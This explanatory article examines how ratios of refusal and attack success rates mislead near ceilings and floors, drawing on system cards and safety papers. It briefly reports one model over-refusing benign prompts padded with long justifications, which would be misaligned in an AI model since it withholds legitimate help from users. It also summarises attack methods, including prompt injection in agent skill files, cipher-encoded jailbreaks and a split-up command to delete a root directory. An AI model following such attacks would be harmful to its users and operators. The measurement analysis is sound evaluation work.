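# Ceiling and floor effects when refusal and attack success rates are compared by ratios

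## Refusal rates, attack success rates and the ratios used to compare them

A ceiling effect is the loss of information, or the distortion, that occurs when a measured rate is close to its highest possible value. A floor effect is the equivalent at the lowest possible value. Both occur in tests of how reliably AI language models refuse harmful requests and whether they still refuse when the requests change in form. On some standard tests, the best models now refuse more than 99 percent of plainly harmful requests. At rates this high, the usual ways of comparing two rates, especially ratios, become unreliable.

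A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The collection includes material on poisons, fraud and much else that the developer doesn't want the model to share. In a later stage, called safety training, the developer teaches the model to decline requests for such material, usually by giving it harmful prompts paired with suitable responses, or by scoring its own responses and reinforcing the harmless ones. No training set contains every way of phrasing a request, so the developer relies on generalization, expecting a model that has learned to refuse a request in one form to refuse it in others.

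### From prompts to a rate

The refusal rate, written p, is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to help with. To measure it, an evaluator gives the model a set of harmful prompts, and a judge decides whether each response is a refusal. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model following written instructions.

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure on a small scale. They drew 280 English prompts from two existing collections. Half were adversarial prompts, which disguise the request (for instance, as role-play), and half were more ordinary harmful questions. They also machine-translated the prompts into five Indian languages, and fluent student reviewers corrected the translations. Three openly available models each responded to all 1,680 prompts, producing 5,040 responses.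 A larger model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, then judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained something harmful. The refusal rate is the share of responses judged to be refusals, and the attack success rate is the share judged to contain something harmful.

More exactly, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having drawn out harmful help. An attempt may be the bare harmful prompt or an altered version of it, say with an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". If J equals 1 when the judge scores attempt i as a success and 0 otherwise, then over n attempts

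ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the distribution of harmful goals the evaluator has in mind, what should count as success, and the conditions of the attack. They argue that two ASRs can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the measurements of them are valid. In their medical example, two-year survival under a new treatment cannot be compared with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients enrolled. The same applies to a ratio of two rates, so both rates need the same judge, model settings and counting rule.

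The counting rule alone can change a rate substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with the model, counts the model as successful in one robustness test only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of eliciting unsafe help, the same model would succeed 99.5 percent of the time with one attempt but only about 61 percent of the time with 100.

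The failure rate, e, is one minus the refusal rate. The arithmetic below treats it as equal to the attack success rate, although judges classify some responses as neither refusals nor harmful help.

### Source and held-out sets

An evaluator needs two sets of prompts to test generalization. The source set resembles the prompts used in safety training, and the held-out set differs from those prompts in language, format, modality (an image instead of text, for example) or context. The subscripts S and H mark the two sets, so p_S is the refusal rate on the source set and e_H is the failure rate on the held-out set.

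Suppose a developer has done all its safety training in English. English prompts are then the source set, and the same prompts translated into Kannada, a language of southern India, can be the held-out set. Translation keeps the requested harm fixed, so a difference between the rates has a fair chance of being due to the language. Averaged over the three models Shukla and colleagues tested, the refusal rate fell from 39.3 percent in English to 21.4 percent in Kannada, while the attack success rate rose from 4.7 to 21.1 percent.

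Outside researchers seldom know exactly what went into a model's safety training, so they can often make only an educated guess about whether a test set is held out. One of the three models in that study, Qwen3-32B, had extensive training on Asian languages. A developer controls the training data, so it can choose held-out prompts more reliably. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks (adversarial prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) from an automated attacker whose output it had never used to generate training data. Those prompts are strictly held out, but they are strange and machine-generated, and may differ from what people will try.

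### Three ratios

The most direct summary is the refusal retention ratio:

R = p_H / p_S

An R of 1 means that the model refuses as often on the new prompts as on the familiar ones, and an R of 0.5 that it refuses half as often. The failure ratio puts the same comparison in terms of what went wrong:

E = e_H / e_S

An E of 1 again means no change, and an E of 4 means four times as many failures per prompt. Recalculated from the Kannada figures, with attack success counted as failure, R is 0.54 and E is 4.5. A reader who saw only R would get a rather different impression from one who saw only E.

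The value of R depends on which English refusal rate is used as the denominator. Shukla and colleagues also compare their Indian-language results with an English refusal rate of 82.7 percent, from an earlier study by Derner and Batistič. With that denominator, the recalculated R for Kannada drops to 0.26. Shukla and colleagues remark that the average refusal rate falls by more than half. This is true against the earlier study's baseline but not against their own, where the largest drop, for Kannada, is 46 percent.

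Neither R nor E takes account of how the model behaved before safety training. Gain retention does:

G = (p_H after training − p_H before) / (p_S after training − p_S before)

G is the improvement on the held-out set divided by the improvement on the source set. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of prompts on both sets before training, then 90 percent on the source set and 66 percent on the held-out set afterwards. R is 0.73, but most of the held-out refusals were there before training. G is 6/30, or 0.2, meaning that only a fifth of the improvement on the source set carried over to the held-out set. Calculating G also requires measuring the model on both sets before training, which outsiders often cannot do.

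"Retention ratio" is not a standardized term. Researchers report the same idea under several names, and the label can also mean something else, so it is safer to look for the formula than the name. Shukla and colleagues write about cross-lingual transfer and describe the change in words, as a four- to fivefold rise in attack success for two of the languages. They credit Wang and colleagues with the phrase "safety drift" for the loss of safety as languages become more distant from English. OpenAI uses the term "robustness generalization." In Sudo's *Thermodynamics of Learning* (2026), by contrast, the "retention ratio" concerns how much of a memory's value, measured as physical work, survives a change of tasks.

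### Near the ceiling in 2026

An exam that everyone finds easy produces a ceiling effect. Good and excellent students all score 98 or 99, so the marks no longer separate them, even though the excellent students may know far more. The ceiling for the refusal rate p is 100 percent. Because the failure rate e is 1 − p, it is at its floor when the refusal rate is at its ceiling.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model in this position. Anthropic tested it in seven languages on single prompts that break the company's usage policy, and reported a harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not assist the requested harm. This is close enough to a refusal rate to use as p. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64 percent overall, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 99.69 percent. Two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 98.70 and 97.95 percent.

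The table gives the published rates by language for two of these models. R and E are recalculated from those rates, with English as the source set for convenience, although the other six languages may well have been used in the safety training too.

| Language | Opus 4.6, harmless | R | E | Sonnet 4.5, harmless | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | – | – | 98.60% | – | – |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.008 | 0.15 | 98.19% | 0.996 | 1.29 |
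| Chinese | 99.64% | 1.005 | 0.40 | 97.34% | 0.987 | 1.90 |
| French | 99.72% | 1.006 | 0.31 | 98.46% | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Korean | 99.72% | 1.006 | 0.31 | 97.09% | 0.985 | 2.08 |
| Russian | 99.61% | 1.005 | 0.44 | 98.04% | 0.994 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.007 | 0.25 | 97.92% | 0.993 | 1.49 |

Every R in the table lies between 0.985 and 1.008, so by that measure language makes almost no difference to either model. Measured by E, however, Sonnet 4.5 fails twice as often in Korean as in English, and Opus 4.6 fails about a seventh as often in Arabic as in English. Anthropic did not report error bars for the separate languages, so some of the spread in E may be chance. R and E would still differ in this way if the rates were exact.

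Anthropic called these tests saturated because recent models score so close to perfect that the results show little about changes in behaviour. It still found them useful for catching a clear regression. To learn more about these changes, it generated an experimental set of 140,000 harder prompts, half harmful and half benign. The purpose of the harmful prompts was less obvious. For instance, a request that openly mentioned trafficking teenagers became a question about offering housing and jobs to young people without family support.

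The harder harmful prompts lowered the models' scores surprisingly little. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.18 percent of them, compared with 99.11 percent of the original English prompts. The English score is a better baseline than the model's overall 99.64 percent because the harder set was in English only, though that set also lacked the category on high-yield explosives. The other three models did slightly worse on the harder prompts than on the original English ones. Opus 4.5 scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than Opus 4.6. With so many prompts, that gap was statistically significant, but Anthropic read the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models.

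The harder benign prompts had a much larger effect. Benign prompts measure over-refusal, the share of innocent requests that a model declines, which has a floor at zero. On the original benign prompts, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the four models, at 0.09 percent, while Opus 4.6 declined 0.68 percent. On the harder ones, which were padded with long justifications, Sonnet 4.5 declined 8.50 percent and Opus 4.6 only 0.04 percent. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat an elaborate backstory as a sign of deceit. Part of the improvement for Opus 4.6 probably comes from the harder prompts' narrower range of languages and topics, as Anthropic notes, but that would not explain Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0.09 to 8.50 percent. The original prompts, on which both models' rates were close to zero, had not shown a difference of that size between them.

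OpenAI's standard tests also became relatively saturated, so it introduced Production Benchmarks, which are sets of difficult conversations representative of real use. It dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads) for the same reason. On the injection tests OpenAI still runs, GPT-6 Astra raised robustness from 96.23 to 99.79 percent in one case and reached 99.99 percent in another. Scores are further from the ceiling on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, where OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

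Harder test sets can introduce selection bias. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it assembled its fixed jailbreak set by instructing attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Older models score low on these prompts partly because the prompts were selected using those models' failures. OpenAI acknowledges this bias in the jailbreak set and warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic. The scores are useful for finding weaknesses, but they probably overstate how much a new model has improved on an old one.

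Some recent figures are below the ceiling. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent on single harmful prompts when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It scored 100 percent on the child-safety prompts in that testing and on a separate set of election prompts. It did less well in conversations of many turns, responding appropriately throughout in 86 percent of the child-safety cases and 69 percent of those on suicide and self-harm. Dividing 86 by 100 would not give a valid R, because the conversations have their own grading criteria.

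Anthropic provided a cleaner comparison in September 2026, when it tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the system prompt of its consumer website, claude.ai. The harmless response rate was 99.53 percent with the prompt and 94.67 percent without it. If the website is treated as the source context and the bare model as the new one, a recalculation from these rates gives an R of 0.95 and an E of about 11. The lower rate is partly due to the grading, which Anthropic deliberately keeps strict to see a wider variety of failures. Many of the responses marked down discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that the newer Fable 5.2, released in November, had slipped somewhat on these measures, though most of the rates were still very high. He suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong.

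### Methods A and B

In a simplified hypothetical example, two teams train copies of the same model with different safety-training methods, A and B. Both teams then test their models on the same 1,000 source prompts and 1,000 held-out prompts, using a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Constructed example | Source refusals | Source failures | Held-out refusals | Held-out failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
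| Method A | 995 (99.5%) | 5 | 950 (95%) | 50 |
| Method B | 900 (90%) | 100 | 840 (84%) | 160 |

Method A's rates are close to the two published for Fable 5.1, so the example is plausible. Method B's rates resemble those of a weaker model, or of a strong model tested on harder prompts.

Model A is safer than model B on these prompts because it fails less often on both sets. A's failures rose from 5 on familiar prompts to 50 on unfamiliar ones, and B's rose from 100 to 160. It is less clear which model generalizes better. Generalization is how much of the safety a method achieves on familiar prompts remains on unfamiliar ones, and a method could be excellent on familiar prompts and still lose much of that safety on unfamiliar ones.

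## How the ratios behave near 100 percent refusal and near zero attack success

The refusal retention ratio R and the failure ratio E rank methods A and B in opposite orders. R is 0.955 for A (95 percent divided by 99.5 percent) and 0.933 for B, so A appears to generalize slightly better. E is 10 for A and 1.6 for B, so by that measure B generalizes far better. In this and the other constructed examples below, the counts represent the models' true rates, so the difference is not due to chance. Gain retention G cannot be calculated here because the example gives no refusal rates from before training.

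### R becomes insensitive

Since each refusal rate is one minus a failure rate,

R = (1 − e_H) / (1 − e_S) = 1 − (e_H − e_S) / (1 − e_S)

Near the ceiling, 1 − e_S is almost 1, so R stays finite and is roughly one minus the difference between the two failure rates. Each extra percentage point of held-out failure lowers R by about 0.01, whether the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, which doubles the failures, or from 20 to 21 percent, which hardly changes them.

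In a constructed example, a model fails on 0.1 percent of source prompts. If it fails on 1 percent of held-out prompts, R is 0.991, and if it fails on 5 percent, R is 0.951. The model helps with five times as many harmful held-out requests in the second case, but R is only about 4 percent lower.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. R is the share of refusals that survive the change of prompts, and in this example nearly all do. But failures cause the harm. If each failure does about the same damage, the expected damage from held-out prompts has risen fivefold, which a reader could easily overlook in a change from 0.991 to 0.951.

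Dividing by the source rate also has little effect when that rate is near 100 percent. If p_S is 99.9 percent and the held-out refusal rate is 0.950, R is 0.951, so a developer could publish the held-out rate alone and lose almost no information. R cannot exceed 1/p_S, which is 1.005 for a model that refuses 99.5 percent of source prompts. If that model refuses at least 90 percent of held-out prompts, its R is between 0.905 and 1.005.

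According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, the choice of prompts or incidental differences in procedure may shift scores on a saturated test by as much as the gap between two models. R can saturate before the failure rates do. Failure rates of 1 and 5 percent are easy to tell apart with enough prompts, but the values of R calculated from the corresponding refusal rates look alike.

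### E grows without limit

E has the opposite problem because its denominator is close to zero. In the next constructed example, the held-out failure rate stays at 5 percent while the source failure rate falls.

| Source failure | Held-out failure | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.960 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.955 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.951 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.950 | 500 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.950 | undefined |

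The model gets safer on source prompts from one row to the next and stays equally safe on held-out prompts, but E gets worse. A team that tracked only E would have a reason not to fix its last few source failures.

E is undefined when the source failure rate is zero. If the held-out rate is above zero, E grows without limit as the source rate approaches zero. If both rates are zero, even this limiting behavior is unclear, because 0/0 could stand for any value.

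The largest possible E also depends on the source rate. Since e_H cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed 1/e_S. Method B fails on 10 percent of source prompts, so its E would reach 10 only if it failed on every held-out prompt. Method A has an E of 10 but fails on only 5 percent of held-out prompts, so the same E can describe a fairly safe model or one that fails on every held-out prompt.

A little algebra connects the two ratios:

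1 − R = (E − 1) × e_S / (1 − e_S)

The share of refusals lost is 9 × 0.005, or about 0.045, for method A and 0.6 × 0.111, or about 0.067, for method B. A's failures grow by a much larger factor than B's, but they start from such a small base that A loses a smaller share of its refusals. This fully explains why R and E rank the two methods differently.

Published ratios with tiny denominators can change greatly for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, analysed logged attacks on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacks hid malicious instructions in the skill files that an agent loads for a task. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 63.09 percent of the time when the agent did not flag the planted instructions and 0.37 percent of the time when it did, a 170-fold difference. No attack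 succeeded in the runs where agents had extra defences, and including those runs would have raised the factor to 360. Bhatti and Vaddina rejected the larger figure because it measures the defences rather than the flagging. The 170-fold figure is also fragile, because the 0.37 percent represents a single successful attack in 269 runs.

The denominator can also come from an assumption. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) studies attacks on drone swarms directed by language models. An attack succeeds in a time slot if the swarm carries out exactly the assignment the attacker wanted. The success rate was 6.6 percent without the defence and 0.1 percent with it. The paper divides both rates by a chance level of 0.0125 percent, the rate for a scheduler that picks assignments uniformly at random, and gets 528 times chance and 8 times chance.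 If the chance level were four times as high, the multiples would fall to 132 and 2. The paper also reports that the defence removed 98.7 percent of the attacker's control in excess of chance, and the same change would raise that figure only to 99.2 percent.

### Fold reductions

Researchers often describe a defence by how many times it reduces the ASR. This is again a ratio of two failure rates, with the rate after the defence in the denominator, so it grows without limit as that rate approaches zero.

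In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used fold reductions to compare how well defences work on familiar attacks and on new variants. A language model writes many imitations of one observed example from each of six jailbreak strategies, and these imitations are used to train a filter that screens incoming prompts. The test attacks used either the same strategies or altered versions of them. For example, one strategy encoded the request with a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and its altered version used Morse code. The best defence reduced the ASR by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones.

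Peng and colleagues also give these results as average reductions of 99.6 and 93.6 percent. Someone who divided 15 by 240 would conclude that the defence kept about 6 percent of its effect on the altered attacks, while someone who divided 93.6 by 99.6 would get 94 percent. About 0.4 percent of the original attack success remained on the unaltered attacks and 6.4 percent on the altered ones, a sixteenfold difference, although the two reductions are only 6 percentage points apart.

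Rounding also makes ratios of rates near zero imprecise. In *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions prevail when those of the developer, the user and other sources conflict. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. Dividing the rates gives a 9.4-fold reduction, but because they are rounded, any value from 8.7 to 10.2 would fit them. The abstract gives the two rates without a multiple, which is the safer choice.

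Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. Attackers eventually succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 7.1 percent against the trained model with an added output monitor. Dividing the two rates gives a 5.1-fold reduction, which rounding hardly affects. Success per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.2 percent, a 7.5-fold reduction, but given the rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from 5.8 to 10.3. The attackers and models were the same in both calculations, but the per-attempt rates are closer to zero, so rounding changes their ratio more.

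One remedy is to publish the difference along with the ratio. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, compares ordinary and adversarial queries both ways. Unless the ratio is exactly 1, readers can recover the underlying rates from the two numbers, since e_S = (e_H − e_S) / (E − 1). For method A, a difference of 4.5 percentage points and an E of 10 give a source failure rate of 4.5/9, or 0.5 percent. An E of 10 alone is compatible with any source rate up to 10 percent.

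### Small denominators in G

The denominator of G is small whenever safety training has little left to improve on the source set.

Suppose a model refuses 97 percent of source prompts before new safety training, perhaps because an earlier developer trained it, and 99.5 percent afterward. On held-out prompts, the rate rises from 90 to 94 percent. The training eliminated five-sixths of the source failures (from 3 to 0.5 percent) but only two-fifths of the held-out failures (from 10 to 6 percent). Yet G is 4/2.5, or 160 percent, which, taken literally, would mean the training worked better on held-out prompts than on source prompts.

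G is also very sensitive to the starting refusal rate on source prompts. If the untrained model had refused 98 percent of them, G would be 267 percent, and at 99 percent it would be 800 percent. If training left the source rate unchanged, G would be undefined. If training lowered the source rate slightly and raised the held-out rate, G would be negative, although most people would call that result good generalization.

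Bhatti and Vaddina met this problem while studying safety routers, which send each request to one of several models. They compared routers with always using the single safest model, and defined a router's deficit as its harm rate minus that model's. When they pulled the router's predictions for individual requests towards each model's average, the deficit shrank 10- to 25-fold, although the single model still had the lower harm rate. They list this factor among their experiments but leave it out of their findings because it is "a ratio of two small deficits". Like the denominator of G, a deficit is a difference that can come very close to zero, though it is not an attack success rate.

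In the same paper, small denominators helped some datasets meet a threshold that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance. They measured how much more harm a fixed model does when it is chosen on training data instead of with hindsight on the test data. They counted this extra harm as large enough to matter if it was at least a tenth of the headroom, the most that a perfect router could gain. Five of six datasets met the threshold. On three of those five, the headroom was at most 1.1 percentage points of harm, and the authors describe the ratios there as ratios of near-zeros. On a set of 99 simple safety prompts, the extra harm was 0.64 points and the headroom 1.06, a ratio of 0.60. A harder set had a ratio of 0.57, with extra harm of 4.54 points and headroom of 7.97. Both sets met the threshold because the rule set no minimum headroom.

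### How the source ceiling cuts off the gain

G can also exceed 100 percent when its denominator is large. For example, a hypothetical model refuses 60 percent of source prompts and 40 percent of held-out prompts before training, and 99 and 85 percent afterwards. The gains are 39 points on the source set and 45 on the held-out set, so G is 115 percent. If the evaluator first converts each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, the gains are 4.19 and 2.14, and G is 51 percent.

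The two answers differ so much because of the ceiling. The source rate started at 60 percent, so it could rise by at most 40 points, and training raised it by 39. Even if the model learns to refuse source prompts much more firmly, the denominator can grow by only one more point, while the held-out rate can still rise by 15. The table follows the same constructed model through training.

| Constructed example | Source refusal | Held-out refusal | G from probabilities | G from log-odds |
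|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | – | – |
| Early | 90% | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| Middle | 99% | 85% | 115% | 51% |
| Late | 99.9% | 95% | 138% | 52% |

Between the middle and late stages, source failures fall tenfold and held-out failures only threefold. G from probabilities still rises, because the source failure rate falls by only 0.9 points while the held-out rate falls by 10. The log-odds column is nearly constant only because the held-out rates in the example were chosen to produce that result, so it is not evidence that real models behave this way.

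If training continued until the model refused everything, G would be 60/40, or 150 percent. In general, a method that reaches 100 percent refusal on both sets has

G = e_H before training / e_S before training

This is the untrained model's failure ratio. So as a method approaches perfection, its G approaches a value that was fixed before training and depends on how hard the two sets were for the untrained model.

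In the results of Guo and colleagues, training raised robustness by 3 points on two tests with unequal room to improve. Scores rose from 0.96 to 0.99 on one version of a test in which users try to extract an answer from a tutoring model, and from 0.88 to 0.91 on a prompt-injection benchmark. The ratio of the two gains is 100 percent, but recalculating from the rounded scores shows that the training eliminated about three-quarters of the failures on the tutoring test and about a quarter on the injection benchmark. On a password-guarding test, the model scored 0.99 before and after training, so the gain was zero and a ratio with it as the denominator is undefined.

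### Zero attack success in ReDiR

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has all of these problems together. It presents ReDiR, a defence for agents against attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns a delete command and another that returns the computer's root directory, then asks the agent to combine the two and run the result. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the conversation so far into eight vectors and feeds them to the base model, which is otherwise unchanged, to steer it away from finishing the job.

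Dai and colleagues trained ReDiR on 55 of 70 file-system tasks, then tested it on all 70 and on 295 tasks not used in training, from eight other tool domains, including databases and online shops. They compared it with other defences, among them MAGE, which keeps a running safety memory of the conversation and checks each action before the agent carries it out. The ASRs in the table are theirs. The ratios are recalculated, with the file-system tasks as the source set and one minus the ASR used as the refusal rate. This overstates the refusal rate because, as Dai and colleagues point out, some attacks fail because of timeouts or invalid actions and not because the agent stopped.

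| Base model and defence | Source ASR | Held-out ASR | R | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 75.7% | 59.0% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, MAGE | 46.4% | 25.4% | 1.39 | 0.55 | 115% |
| Qwen, ReDiR | 2.9% | 6.1% | 0.97 | 2.1 | 73% |
| Ministral, none | 78.6% | 41.0% | – | – | – |
| Ministral, MAGE | 38.6% | 15.9% | 1.37 | 0.41 | 63% |
| Ministral, ReDiR | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | undefined | 52% |
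| Gemma, none | 75.7% | 63.4% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, MAGE | 37.1% | 33.6% | 1.06 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Gemma, ReDiR | 12.9% | 6.8% | 1.07 | 0.53 | 90% |

With Ministral as the base model, ReDiR stopped every attack on both sets. The zero is not due to rounding, since one success in 295 tasks would have appeared as 0.3 percent, but the true rate may still be slightly above zero. E is 0/0, which is undefined. G is 52 percent, the lowest value in the table, although no other defence in it stopped every attack. The undefended Ministral agent had an ASR of 41.0 percent on the held-out tasks and 78.6 percent on the source tasks, so the G of a perfect defence can be only 41.0/78.6. MAGE has a higher G, even though it let through more than a third of the source attacks and about a sixth of the held-out ones.

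With Qwen, all three ratios favour MAGE, although ReDiR let through far fewer attacks on both sets. The ratios partly reflect a real difference, since ReDiR's ASR roughly doubled outside its training domain while MAGE's fell by almost half. Part of MAGE's fall is probably due to easier tasks, because attacks on the undefended Qwen agent also succeeded less often in the held-out domains. ReDiR's E of 2.1 has a denominator of only two successful attacks in 70 tasks, most of which it had trained on.

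Averaging over the three base models does not help, because different ways of averaging give conflicting results. The mean of ReDiR's failure ratios is 1.3, which suggests that it does worse on unfamiliar tools, but this mean has to leave out Ministral, the model on which the defence worked best, because its ratio is undefined. Dividing ReDiR's average held-out ASR by its average source ASR gives 0.82, which suggests that it does better on unfamiliar tools.

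Ministral's zeros are also specific to this kind of attack. On AgentDojo, a separate prompt injection benchmark, ReDiR lowered Ministral's ASR only from 17.1 to 11.8 percent. That is a substantial failure rate on a new kind of attack, but E can't be calculated here either because the source rate is zero.

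## Four scales for the same loss, and when they rank methods differently

R and E are ratios, but taking logarithms turns each of them into a subtraction. Both then have the same form as a plain difference in percentage points:

loss = f(p_S) − f(p_H)

Here f is a scale, an increasing function applied to each refusal rate before the subtraction. A positive loss means the model refuses a smaller share of held-out prompts than of source prompts. The choice of f can change which of two safety-training methods has the larger loss.

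### What one percentage point costs

The table lists four choices of f, with the cost of losing a single percentage point of refusal at three starting rates.

| Scale | f(p) | Loss | 99% to 98% | 50% to 49% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | p | p_S − p_H | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| R scale | ln p | −ln R | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| E scale | −ln(1 − p) | ln E | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
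| Log-odds | ln(p / (1 − p)) | ln(E / R) | 0.703 | 0.040 | 0.703 |

A higher R means a smaller loss on the R scale, while a higher E means a larger loss on the E scale. The minus sign in −ln(1 − p) serves only to make the function increase with p. Each scale has its own units, so losses can be compared along a row but not down a column.

On the R scale, a percentage point lost at 99 percent refusal counts half as much as a point lost at 50 percent. On the E scale it counts 35 times as much, because it doubles the failures, and on the log-odds scale nearly 18 times as much. The log-odds scale is equally steep near the ceiling and the floor, while the R scale is steep only near the floor and the E scale only near the ceiling.

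Probit is similar to log-odds. It converts a refusal rate into the point on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the area below it. A drop from 99 to 98 percent is a loss of 0.273 on this scale and a drop from 50 to 49 percent is a loss of 0.025, so the first loss is about 11 times as large. The scale fits an account of recall that memory researchers use. In *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025), a person recalls a memory only if its strength exceeds a threshold, so the share recalled depends both on how fast each memory fades and on how many memories lie near the threshold. If a model's tendency to refuse varied from prompt to prompt along a normal curve, and a change of language weakened it equally for every prompt, the probit loss would measure that weakening.

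### The odds ratio is E divided by R

The odds of failure are the failures per refusal, e/p. A model that fails on 5 percent of prompts has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Dividing the held-out odds by the source odds gives the odds ratio of failure:

(e_H / p_H) / (e_S / p_S) = (e_H / e_S) / (p_H / p_S) = E / R

The log-odds loss is the logarithm of this odds ratio, ln E − ln R, so it equals the sum of the losses on the E and R scales. In the table above, 0.693 + 0.010 = 0.703.

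Near the refusal ceiling, R is close to 1, so dividing E by R hardly changes it. If a model refuses at least 95 percent of held-out prompts, R cannot be below 0.95, so the odds ratio exceeds E by at most about 5 percent and the log-odds loss almost equals ln E.

In medicine E would be a risk ratio, and the same approximation is standard. The tutorial *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* compares hospital readmissions after two procedures. With 15 readmissions among 200 patients and 10 among another 200, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.54. With 150 and 100 readmissions, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the odds ratio is 3. The identity explains why the odds ratio changes, because the ratio of patients not readmitted, the counterpart of R, is 0.97 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Berrington de González and Cox (2007),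 in *Interpretation of Interaction*, make the more general point that when probabilities are small, effects that add on the log-odds scale very nearly multiply the probabilities.

The split between R and E also has a medical precedent. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, recounts how Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, asked in 1958 whether researchers should count the living or the dead. A treatment's percentage increase in survivors is often quite different from its percentage decrease in deaths, although both describe the same patients. R corresponds to counting survivors and E to counting deaths.

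### Two pairs of methods

The next table puts methods A and B on all four scales and adds another constructed pair, C and D.

| Constructed example | Source failure | Held-out failure | Points lost | R | E | Log-odds loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5 | 0.955 | 10 | 2.35 |
| Method B | 10% | 16% | 6 | 0.933 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| Method C | 10% | 50% | 40 | 0.556 | 5 | 2.20 |
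| Method D | 1% | 6% | 5 | 0.949 | 6 | 1.84 |

As before, A ranks higher by R and B ranks higher by E. Percentage points give the same ranking as R, while log-odds and probit give the same ranking as E. A leads by only 1.5 points, or 0.022 in R, but its log-odds loss is more than four times B's, and its probit loss is 0.93 compared with 0.29 for B. An evaluator who chose log-odds to avoid E's problems near zero would still get E's ranking, because the two measures are nearly the same at these rates.

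E and log-odds rank C and D differently. C does better on E because its failures grew fivefold, while D's grew sixfold. D does better on log-odds, as it does on R and percentage points. The odds ratio is E divided by R. C now refuses only half of the held-out prompts, and its R of 0.556 makes its odds ratio 9, well above its E of 5. D's R of 0.949 makes its odds ratio 6.3, only slightly above its E of 6.

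This is a known problem in epidemiology. *Distributional interaction* points out that odds ratios can make an effect appear to differ between groups when the risk ratios are the same. If D's held-out failure rate were 5 percent instead of 6, C and D would both have an E of 5, but their odds ratios would be 9 and 5.2.

### When a change of scale can reverse the ranking

Take any two methods, X and Y, with refusal rates x_S and x_H for X and y_S and y_H for Y. On the scale f, X lost more than Y when

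f(x_S) − f(x_H) > f(y_S) − f(y_H)

Moving two terms across the inequality gives

f(x_S) − f(y_S) > f(x_H) − f(y_H)

So X lost more than Y exactly when its lead over Y is larger on the source set than on the held-out set. Applying an increasing function to the rates can change the size of a lead, but not which method is ahead.

**If methods X and Y swap ranks between the sets, their losses rank the same way on every scale.** Suppose X refuses more often than Y on source prompts and less often on held-out prompts. In a constructed example, X falls from 99 to 90 percent and Y from 95 to 92 percent. The left side of the second inequality is then positive and the right side negative, whatever f is, so X lost more.

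**If the source rates are equal, the held-out rates alone determine which method lost more.** The left side is zero, so X lost more exactly when it refuses less often on the held-out set. This is why it helps to match methods on their source rates before comparing them. Similarly, if the held-out rates are equal, the method with the higher source rate lost more.

**If X is ahead on both sets and both methods lose refusals, X lost more on some scales and Y lost more on others.** To see why, put the four rates in order. The highest is x_S and the lowest is y_H. The other two, x_H and y_S, lie between them in either order. Call the larger of these two M and the smaller m. Since f(x_H) + f(y_S) is the same as f(M) + f(m),

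X's loss − Y's loss = [f(x_S) − f(M)] − [f(m) − f(y_H)]

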